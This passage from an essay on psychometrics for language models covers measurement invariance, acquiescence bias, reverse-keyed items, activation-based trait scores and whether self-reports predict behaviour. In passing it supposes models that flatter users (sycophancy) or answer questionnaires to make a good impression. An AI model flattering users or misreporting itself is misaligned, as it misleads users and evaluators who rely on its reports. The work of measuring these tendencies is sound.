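To claim that ten wordings agree, an evaluator needs all 45 pairs to pass. Model C complies 20% of the time on half its wordings and never on the rest, so it fails at a margin of 5 points however many times the evaluator runs it. At a margin of 25 points, it passes given enough runs. Either result applies only to the ten wordings tested.

### How the score relates to the trait

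Measurement invariance has a standard definition, which William Meredith gave in 1993 and which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply to language models. If X is the score, θ the level of the trait, g the group a respondent belongs to and F the distribution of scores, a measure is invariant when

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

A trait measure is invariant if the distribution of scores at any given trait level is the same in every group. Psychologists usually apply this to groups of people. If an extraversion questionnaire is invariant between Boston and San Francisco, two equally extraverted people have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever city they live in. For language models, the groups can be prompt formats. A sycophancy measure is then invariant if equally sycophantic models have the same distribution of scores in every format.

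Most tests assume a straight-line relation between trait and score:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score when the trait is at zero. The loading is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. Error covers everything else, including random sampling. Each format can have its own intercept, loading and amount of error.

### Three models in three formats

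Three imaginary models, D, E and F, have true sycophancy levels of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows their expected scores in three formats.

| Format | Intercept | Loading | Model D (trait 1) | Model E (trait 2) | Model F (trait 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Within any one format, the order of the models is right, and E lies halfway between D and F. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is most sycophantic can use any of the formats, provided all three models get the same one. But Format 3 shrinks a gap of 1 point to 0.2, so detecting the gap takes 25 times as many responses if the error is equally large in every format.

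Formats 1 and 2 have the same loading, so score differences are comparable between them. Model F leads D by 2 points in both. If further training moved a model from level 1 to level 3, its score would rise by 2 points in both formats but by only 0.4 in format 3, where the evaluator might conclude that training had changed little.

Levels are not comparable across any pair of formats. Model E scores 2 in format 1 and 2.5 in format 2, although the model is the same. Comparing scores across formats 1 and 3 can reverse the order of two models, since D scores 2.2 in format 3 and E, which is more sycophantic, scores 2 in format 1. This could easily happen when two laboratories test their own models with their own prompts and publish the results side by side.

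An evaluator who knows the intercepts and loadings can undo the distortion. Model F's 2.6 in format 3 becomes (2.6 − 2)/0.2 = 3, the correct level. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), a survey of people who do paid online tasks, recommends this kind of correction for comparing countries whose intercepts differ. But in format 3 the correction also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 in the score becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimated trait.

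The example also shows why steady scores from one model are not enough to show invariance. A model at level 2.5 would score 2.5 in both format 1 and format 3, so it would pass any equivalence test between them, even though the two formats relate the score to the trait very differently. The evidence would be much stronger if several models at different levels each scored the same in both formats, because two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line.

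### The levels of invariance

Psychologists divide measurement invariance into levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every format | What an evaluator may then compare across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between models, and how strongly the trait goes with other variables |
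| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the amount of error | The spread of raw scores as well as their averages |

If formats 1, 2 and 3 each described a whole questionnaire, all three could be configurally invariant, but only formats 1 and 2 would have metric invariance, and no pair would have scalar invariance. Strict invariance is rare. *Collaborative Preferences for Learning Mathematics* (2025), which followed students' answers over a semester, found scalar but not strict invariance and argues that scalar invariance is normally enough for comparing averages.

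In real data nobody observes the trait, so the evaluator has to ask several questions about it and infer it from what the answers have in common. The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The evaluator first fits the straight-line model to every question in every format, letting the loadings and intercepts differ between formats. The evaluator then refits it with the loadings forced to be equal across formats, then also the intercepts, and finally also the error variances. If the fit gets much worse at one step, the condition added there is probably false.

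A chi-square test can show whether the loss of fit is statistically significant, but it has the same weakness as the test for a difference between two wordings: small samples tend to pass, and very large ones fail because of trivial differences. Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which is at most 1 and compares the model with one in which all the questions are unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, a condition fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) analyses a survey of 9,491 boys and girls. Requiring equal loadings and requiring equal intercepts both worsened the fit significantly, but they lowered the CFI by only 0.0003 and 0.0042 respectively, and the analysis accepted both conditions.

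Researchers do not always follow the rule. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had language models simulate survey respondents and tested whether a scale worked equally well for the simulated men and women. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI only from 0.954 to 0.953, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.932, a drop of about twice the usual limit. The paper reports only limited evidence of scalar invariance, yet counts its hypothesis as supported.

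The CFI rule works like an equivalence margin, but it sets a limit on fit rather than on points of sycophancy. A measure can pass even if the formats shift scores by more than the evaluator would accept. A careful evaluator would also convert the estimated differences in intercepts and loadings into score points and compare those with a margin fixed in advance.

When a few questions cause the failure, the evaluator can settle for *partial invariance*, which lets those questions have different parameters in each format and relies on the rest to link the formats. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) did this with a bilingual survey. Two questions behaved differently in the two languages, and letting their parameters differ left the other estimates almost unchanged. When a format affects every question a little, *approximate invariance* is a better fit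 because it allows all the parameters to vary slightly. The evaluator might assume, for example, that differences in intercepts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and then check whether any question's difference is much larger than that.

When a format raises the score on every question, neither method shows whether it raised the intercepts or made the models more sycophantic. Because the same models answer in every format, the evaluator can assume that their trait levels stay the same and count the shift as evidence against scalar invariance. This assumption is reasonable for a change from numbers to letters, but less reasonable for a hypothetical framing, which may really change how a model behaves.

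### Who are the respondents?

A loading describes how scores rise with the trait from one respondent to the next. In statistical terms it is

loading = Cov(score, trait) / Var(trait)

If every respondent has the same level of the trait, the denominator is zero and the loading is undefined. Psychologists avoid this by testing hundreds of people, but an evaluator testing one language model has, on the most natural view, only one respondent.

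Lin therefore holds that measurement invariance does not apply to studies of a single model, and counts agreement between rewordings as a form of reliability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also checks reliability with rephrased questions and reversed answer options. But Lin adds that an invariance test may be necessary when researchers compare scores between systematically varied sets of prompts and interpret the gap as a difference in the trait. This test requires a population of respondents, and researchers have tried three kinds of population.

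One requirement is a population of many models. This assumes that the models differ in the trait, that a single straight line describes them all, and that they are independent of one another. The last assumption is doubtful. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists about 4,500 models, but that many derive from a few pre-trained ones. A hundred variants of one Llama model therefore don't count as a hundred independent respondents. Repeated runs of the same model don't add respondents either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each question to every model 30 times and collected about 258,000 answers, but still put the effective sample size at 25.

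Another option is to have one model play many personas. This provides as many respondents as the evaluator needs, but it assumes that the differences between one model's personas have the same structure as the differences between models. A model might play a flatterer and a blunt critic equally well in every format while its own default behaviour shifts from format to format. The test would then show that format does not affect how well the model plays personas, which is useful for simulating survey respondents but provides little evidence about the model's own sycophancy.

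The remaining option is to treat repeated samples from one model as different individuals. Sühr and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory, 100 times at a temperature of 1. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness, had a standardised loading of 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in the GPT-4 sample. Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% of the item's variance for people and about 6% for GPT-4 (the squares of the loadings).

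Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality, though they concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. A deeper problem is that this kind of test cannot provide evidence for a stable trait even where one exists. If GPT-4 has one stable level of open-mindedness, its 100 samples do not differ in the trait, and any variation in its answers is error. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. With a perfectly consistent model, they would have to leave out all 60 and would have no loadings to estimate.

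### Tests of human questionnaires

The best-known attempt to test invariance on language models is *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* by Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023). They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long superseded, and compared the results with human data. In two set-ups, the models answered as 100 different personas, each made up of a few short statements such as "I love to hike". One of these set-ups presented each question in a new conversation, while the other kept earlier questions and answers in view. Another set-up used no personas and varied the responses by fixing the answer to the first question.

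In human data the 60 items fall into five clear blocks, one for each trait. None of the three language models reproduced these blocks in any set-up. The researchers then fitted several versions of the human model, treating a CFI of at least 0.95 as acceptable. The table gives the results for personas with earlier answers visible.

| Respondents | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
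|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Humans | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 (a different questionnaire) |

The simplest version fitted GPT-4 and people about equally badly. Adding sub-factors, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, improved the fit for people and worsened it for GPT-4. A version that also allowed for a general tendency to agree fitted people acceptably or nearly so, but the software could not fit it to any of the language-model data. Because the language models failed at the configural level, Sühr and colleagues did not go on to the multi-group test of equal loadings and intercepts.

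The usual reliability figures still looked excellent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers within a scale correlate, was 0.94 for Llama 2, 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. An evaluator who checked only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire worked better on Llama 2 than on people.

The failure may be partly due to the personas, which, like those Schwager and colleagues used, may have carried too little information about the traits. A hundred completed questionnaires is also a small sample for a factor model with 60 items. A separate experiment avoided both problems because it used no personas and no factor analysis. On a 50-item questionnaire, all three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by margins of 0.6 to 1.5 points. The average margin among about a million people was near zero. GPT-4's margin was within the human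 range, though larger than that of 89% of respondents.

Later work has not overturned the finding, but it has not repeated the BFI-2 test on a large set of newer models either. Contreras cites the earlier failures and wrote 300 new questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, then gave them to 25 much more recent models. Five factors emerged, and their loadings were nearly the same in both halves of the data. Yet the CFI was only 0.646, even for a lenient version of the five-factor model. Contreras puts more weight on the recurring loadings than on fit, which is defensible with 25 respondents. But these questions would also fail by the standard Sühr and colleagues applied.

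Invariance has held up better in some tests of digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person after reading facts about that person. Each person's twin counts as a separate respondent. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether Big Five answers had the same structure in twins and humans, and found that the result depended on both the model and the contents of the prompt. When the prompt contained only demographic facts, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b matched the human structure with every question included, while DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus matched it only after the researchers removed some questions. When the prompt contained the person's results in experiments on heuristics and biases, Qwen 3.5 Plus failed at the configural level.

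Of these tests, only the factor analysis by Contreras used models' answers alone. The others compare humans with models, or with roles that models play. Such comparisons bear on whether a human questionnaire measures a human trait in a model, not on whether a measure works the same way in two prompt formats. A questionnaire could fail an invariance test between humans and models and still relate scores to some trait of the models in the same way in every format.

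### Prompt formats as the groups

No published study appears to run the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar tests on a trait with prompt formats as the groups. The large studies of rewording compare scores. Schwager and colleagues, for example, compared whole distributions of answers, but not loadings or intercepts. Shao and colleagues looked for individual questions that models answered differently in Chinese and English. They state that this is not a test of *differential item functioning*, the technical name for a question that works differently in two groups at the same trait level, because they did not adjust for the trait. Without that adjustment, a model that is more agreeable in Chinese would score higher on all the agreeableness questions, even if each question worked the same way in both languages.

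A result from Contreras gives some idea of what a full test might find. Contreras wrote two kinds of question for the same 12 tendencies: statements to rate from 1 to 5, and short scenarios with four possible responses. If both kinds measured the same tendencies, they should have ranked the 25 models in a similar order. The average correlation between them was −0.067, which suggests a failure at the configural level. But the scenarios also differed from the statements in content, and with only five scenarios per tendency, unreliable scenario scores may explain some of the disagreement.

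Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to answer as a typical human. Loadings changed between the two. They tended to shrink most on questions where the models disagreed much more under the neutral instructions, such as those about inner speech and empathy, although the correlation was weak (−0.215). This is evidence against metric invariance across two different tasks, answering about oneself and describing a typical human, rather than across paraphrases of the same task.

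The closest thing to a formal test concerns ability rather than character. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated about 100 models as respondents and languages as the groups. One test used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each language, they estimated every problem's difficulty, which corresponds to the intercept, and its discrimination, which corresponds to the loading because it describes how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. They then measured how closely the languages agreed in ranking the problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings of 11 languages would average about 0.09. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

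Estimation error does not seem to explain the low figure for discrimination, since estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language. A further analysis used the steadiest quarter of the problems to put all languages on one scale, and traced the instability to particular problems rather than to whole languages. Partial invariance was designed for this pattern, though this analysis would miss a shift that also affected the steadiest problems. Translation is a bigger change than rewording, so prompt formats may disturb the loadings less.

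Dhar and colleagues show that a test across formats is feasible. An evaluator could write 12 questions about sycophancy, put each into four formats and give them to 100 models, with 20 runs per question so that random sampling matters little. That makes 96,000 responses, about 7% of the number needed to sample one model ten times on every prompt in Schwager and colleagues' version of the Big Five Inventory. The analysis would have to allow for correlated errors, because the same models answer the same questions in every format. Finding enough models is harder than collecting the responses. Dhar and colleagues reached 100 by using open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and there are far fewer independently developed frontier models. An evaluator could estimate the loadings and intercepts on small models and apply them to a frontier model, but would have to assume that the same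 line relates trait to score in both.

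## Can a score stay steady and still not measure the trait?

A hypothetical model G answers "4" to every item on a five-point questionnaire, however an evaluator words the item or orders the options. Its score has zero range and zero between-prompt variance, so it passes an equivalence test at any margin. G scores 4 on a neuroticism scale with items such as "I worry about things", but 2 on one with items such as "I keep my cool", where agreement counts against neuroticism. Neither score measures G's character, because G's answers do not depend on the items' content.

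In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. Five of them, ranging from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, answered every item with the same number. These five are extreme cases of response bias. Other models' answers depend partly on the question but still lean towards one end of the scale, and the experiment measured how much of the difference between models comes from this lean.

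### Separating the trait from the bias

The study used 29 instruments. Five came from the personality questionnaire, one for each Big Five trait, and the other 24 came from a battery on risk, which includes both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. In the main condition, they presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. They compared the models' results with existing data from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk.

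The analysis relies on the direction in which items count. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait. Agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Meyer and colleagues write each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait level, b the response bias and ε noise. The key k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them all the same way.

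Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean answer to the forward items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse items, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates b, and adding them eliminates θ, which gives the two estimators:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on a five-point scale, whose midpoint m is 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, and its bias is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is close to the midpoint on the trait but has a one-point bias towards agreement. An evaluator who used only the forward items would report 4.2. One who used only the reverse items would flip the scale, so that high scores again mean more of the trait, and report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. Both scores could be perfectly repeatable, even though they fall on opposite sides of the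 midpoint.

For model G, F and R are both 4, so the trait estimate is 3 and the bias is 1. The formula gives the midpoint, 3, for any model that answers forward and reverse items alike, so this estimate does not show that G is moderately neurotic. An evaluator would need items of different strength to tell a moderate trait from no trait. A moderately anxious respondent would agree with "I sometimes worry" and disagree with "I panic every day", while G would give both the same answer. The equation has no term for item strength, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

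### How much of the difference between models is bias?

If trait and bias vary independently across respondents, the correlation between F and R shows which varies more. With Var(θ) and Var(b) for the two variances, and enough items for noise to be negligible,

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

bias share = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)) = (1 + ρ)/2

Among people, the correlation for neuroticism was −0.82, which gives a bias share of 9%. People who agreed that they worry tended to deny that they keep their cool. Among models, the correlation was +0.68, for a share of 84%, because models that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with its opposite too. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Without the five constant responders, the correlations among models still ran from 0.55 to 0.74,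 which corresponds to bias shares of about 78% to 87%.

These shares describe differences between models, not what makes up one model's answers. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, bias would explain all the variation between them, even though each had the trait. This is plausible, because developers train assistants to have similar manners. But a shared pleasant character should have produced high trait estimates for agreeableness and low ones for neuroticism. Instead, the estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits.

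The bias also explains why questionnaires can look reliable when they are not. Meyer and colleagues measured the apparent consistency of the models' answers by the average correlation between items. Across the 29 instruments, this consistency correlated at −0.95 with the proportion of reverse-keyed items, compared with only −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was an excellent 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52.

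This pattern appeared in all ten prompt conditions the researchers tried, whether or not earlier items stayed in view and whether the answer scale ran forwards or backwards. Individual models' biases were also stable in size and direction within the same type of instrument. Both traits and response biases can be stable, so a test of stability cannot tell them apart.

Newer and larger models do somewhat better. Bias fell only slightly with model size among the open models, but its average magnitude was 0.23 in the proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Meyer and colleagues treat their results as descriptive because they tested only ten proprietary models. They also note that they studied only two domains, tested each model only in its default state and included no models without post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor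 into an assistant. Their equation leaves out other habits, such as a preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint. Many items also presuppose a human life ("I like to go to parties"), so the study leaves open whether the models lack stable dispositions or these instruments fail to detect them.

### Which biases does an average cancel?

When a fraction p of the items are reverse-keyed, the usual questionnaire score is the average over all items after flipping the reverse ones. By the equation above, its expected value is

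score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

For the model with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, the score depends on p as follows.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

Paraphrasing does not change p. An evaluator who writes 100 paraphrases of every forward item will still get 4.2, with a very small standard error. The bias cancels only if as many items in the ensemble raise the score as lower it.

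The evaluator also has to balance the ensemble against the bias the model actually has. If a model prefers high numbers, reversing the scale on half the items, so that 1 means "strongly agree", would cancel the preference. If it prefers to agree whatever the number, reverse-keyed items will help but reversing the scale will not. Reversing the scale on every item helps in neither case, because the bias still shifts every score in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half the items as an easier alternative to writing new ones, but have not tested this.

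The same design works for behaviour. Suppose a user gets a sum wrong and asks, "Am I right?" A sycophantic model says yes, but so does a model that says yes to everything, and paraphrasing the question won't distinguish them. If the user asks "Am I wrong?" instead, the sycophantic model says no, while the other model still says yes, which corrects the user. In an ensemble with equal numbers of both questions, the sycophantic model flatters the user 100% of the time and the other model 50%. A model that flatters at random half the time would also score 50%, so the evaluator should report the score for each question as well as the average.

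Behavioural tasks without such a balance are no less prone to bias than questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on the risk instruments, which include the lottery choices, than on the personality items.

### Answers that should change with the meaning

Balanced keying is one case of a broader requirement: a model's answers should stay the same when only the wording changes and should differ when the meaning changes. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, state both halves of this requirement and measure them together. They call what the user wants to know the *purpose* of a prompt, and split the variance of a model's answers Y into three parts:

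Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | purpose]) + E[Var(E[Y | prompt] | purpose)] + E[Var(Y | prompt)]

The first part is sensitivity to purpose. The second is sensitivity to phrasing, which is the variance between prompts for a single question, averaged over questions. The third is the variance within each prompt, also averaged over questions. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

Kunievsky and Evans wrote 15 practical questions, each with one detail that they could change. One was how many 10-foot trucks it takes to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English, then checking that the meaning had not changed. They kept the 50 most varied wordings and collected 50 free-form answers to each wording at each of the three values, for a total of 7,500 answers per question and model. The table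 gives the shares for two models on the truck question.

| Model | Purpose (number of boxes) | Phrasing | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Both models' answers change little when the question is rephrased. But the number of boxes explains almost none of the variation in the smaller model's answers, so its stability across phrasings is not evidence that it understood the question.

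A small share of the variance can also hide a large effect. The total variance was about 3,400 for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. For the smaller model, 4.8% of the total is a standard deviation of about 13 trucks between the averages for different wordings, though some of that may be noise, since each average comes from 50 erratic answers. For the larger model, that standard deviation was about a quarter of a truck. Evaluators should therefore report the variances in their original units alongside the shares.

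Sensitivity to purpose also has limits as a criterion. Kunievsky and Evans deliberately measure consistency rather than correctness, so a model that recommended fewer trucks for more boxes would score well. Low sensitivity can also be appropriate. When models were asked how long it takes to travel to Sydney from various cities, the city explained at most 1.4% of the variance in any model, which would be reasonable if the journeys take similar times. The evaluator has to know in advance which changes of meaning should alter the answer, and in which direction.

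Reverse-keyed items show how a model's answers should change when its trait stays the same. When "I worry about things" is replaced with "I keep my cool", the raw answer has to move to the other side of the scale for the neuroticism score to stay the same. Similarly, a model that stays honest should say yes when a user's sum is right and no when it is wrong.

### Scores from internal activations

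Another way to get steadier scores is to compute them from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) measure the Big Five traits this way and argue that the resulting scores are better because they vary less across prompts.

To measure extraversion, for example, they have a model answer open-ended questions under three instructions: to be very outgoing, to be very withdrawn, and a neutral one. They average the activations under each instruction, giving h₊, h₋ and h₀. The line from h₋ to h₊ represents the trait, and the position of the neutral average along it is

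w = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|²

which they limit to values between 0 and 1. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the outgoing and the withdrawn replies for extraversion from 0 to 100. With S₊ and S₋ as the average ratings, the model's score is

score = S₋ + w(S₊ − S₋)

If the withdrawn replies average 10, the outgoing ones average 90 and w is 0.4, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Ma and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten sets of prompts. For every model and trait, the activation score had a lower standard deviation than two questionnaires and a judge's direct ratings of open-ended replies. The questionnaires are a poor comparison because their variants reworded the same items, while the activation score and the direct ratings used different questions about the same trait. The direct ratings are a fairer comparison. The table shows the mean and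 standard deviation over the ten sets of questions for two traits.

| Model | Neuroticism, direct rating | Neuroticism, activation score | Extraversion, direct rating | Extraversion, activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 ± 5.0 | 35.2 ± 1.4 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

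For neuroticism, the activation method cut the standard deviations to about a third. But it also reduced the gap between the highest and lowest models from 16.7 points to 4.4, so it is no better at telling the models apart. On the other four traits, the standard deviations shrank by more than the gaps did, so precision improved. For extraversion, however, the two methods rank the three models in opposite orders. The direct ratings were so unstable that their order may be accidental, but the activation scores could be steady and still rank the models incorrectly.

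Part of the steadiness comes from the formula. The score always lies between the two averages S₋ and S₊, both of which come from instructions to exaggerate the trait or its opposite. If Ma and colleagues had set w to 0.5 for every model, the scores might have been even steadier, but they would have contained no information about how the model behaves under a neutral instruction.

Ma and colleagues say their main claim is that the method reduces variance, not that it gives accurate levels. They also say that the neutral activations may not lie close to the line between the two extremes. Their mathematical justification assumes that trait scores change almost linearly with activations, which is the assumption that most needs evidence. They did not test whether the scores predict behaviour. Until someone does, their results support the claim that the method is precise, but not that it measures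 personality. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of proprietary models usually lack.

### Do stable self-reports predict behaviour?

Balanced keying cannot detect every way of answering that is unrelated to behaviour. A model that has learned to make a good impression will deny that it worries and agree that it stays calm. Its bias estimate will be zero and its neuroticism estimate low, however the items are paraphrased. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method attributes such answers to the trait. An evaluator has to compare the answers with what the model does to find out whether they describe anything beyond the questionnaire.

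Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation to six open models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant. Training reduced the variability of the self-reports by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. The researchers then tested 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed. Other tasks measured social bias and honesty, with honesty judged by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

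About 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on its sycophancy.

This is good evidence against reading a model's questionnaire scores like a person's, but weaker evidence that self-reports carry no information. If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, about 5% of the associations would be significant at the usual threshold, rather than the observed 24%, although repeated runs of the same 12 models may have inflated the 24%. A trait could also reliably predict behaviour in a direction that is unusual for people, and the 52% figure would count this as a failure.

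Results for individual models are even harder to interpret. The share of associations in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, and only the last was clearly above chance. But Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each language model, so these figures describe how changes in a model's self-report relate to changes in its behaviour across prompts, temperatures and runs. A model with a perfectly stable self-report would have no changes to relate to its behaviour. Testing whether stable self-reports predict behaviour requires comparing different models, and 12 models is a small number for that.

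Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured behaviour closer to ordinary chatbot use. They took 104 real requests for advice or discussion, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how much each reply resembled their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. Together, the ratings and questionnaire answers linked particular replies to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues computed the probability that each of eight open models would produce each reply, and built a profile of each model from the replies it favoured.

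The table gives the average correlation between the order in which two methods ranked a model's values or traits.

| Methods compared | Ten values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agree well, but neither predicts well which replies a model favours. An evaluator could easily mistake their agreement for evidence of a trait. The questionnaires did predict which replies people identified with, so the replies are at least somewhat related to the traits.

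Song and colleagues think that models recognise what an item measures and answer accordingly. Seven of the models could usually identify the trait or value behind a questionnaire item but almost never the one behind a realistic reply. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The five traits explained 49% of the variation in the answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. For the values questionnaire the fall was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. The rewrites also made some items more specific, which might itself lower consistency, because a talkative person need not outlast everyone else in a conversation.

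Reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour. Song and colleagues scored each reply by adding up the log-probabilities of its words, which tends to penalise long replies whatever values they express. The gap between the two kinds of profile remained when they corrected for length. But the researchers supplied the replies, and a model that assigns a fairly high probability to a considerate reply may still write something else when it answers freely.

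## Can a trait exist when the invariance test fails?

A model might have a trait even if its scores fail an invariance test. Survey researchers have argued about this possibility for a decade, because the questionnaires they use to compare countries often fail such tests.

### Can the test itself mislead?

The argument began with indices of political values that researchers compute from international surveys. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recounts that Alemán and Woods tested one such index for invariance across countries in 2015. Rudnev and a colleague had tried a similar test, but the countries differed so much that their statistical models never converged. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied that such differences are meaningful and that researchers can ignore them if they know what they are measuring. Rudnev disagrees but finds the challenge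 useful.

In 2021 Welzel and colleagues showed mathematically that, on a scale with fixed ends, groups with different averages can fail the invariance test because of arithmetic alone. A failure therefore does not prove that the groups understand the questions differently.

Suppose an evaluator tests two families of three models each and scores them from 0 to 5 on two questions about sycophancy. A model's score on question 1 equals its true level of sycophancy, and its score on question 2 is one point below that level, but neither score can exceed 5.

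| | True levels | Scores on question 1 | Scores on question 2 | Loading, question 1 | Loading, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder family | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More sycophantic family | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second family, the ceiling halves the loading on question 1, so a test of equal loadings would fail even though the same rule produced every score.

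Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that some versions of factor analysis are designed for scales with a few ordered answers. These can treat a 5 as "at least this much", so scores that pile up at the top need not lower the loading. They don't work when every model gets the top score on every question, because there are then no differences to analyse.

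Ceilings are likely in evaluations of language models, since large models tend to give extreme ratings and a well-trained model may refuse nearly every harmful request. Even if a ceiling is only arithmetic, it can make comparisons between model families misleading. On question 1, the gap between the lowest and highest model is 2 points in the first family and 1 point in the second, which wrongly suggests that the second family is more uniform.

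Welzel and colleagues also argue that failing the test does little harm in practice. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), they judge an index by how well it predicts and explains other variables, and report that their index of emancipative values does this well even though it fails the test. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable.

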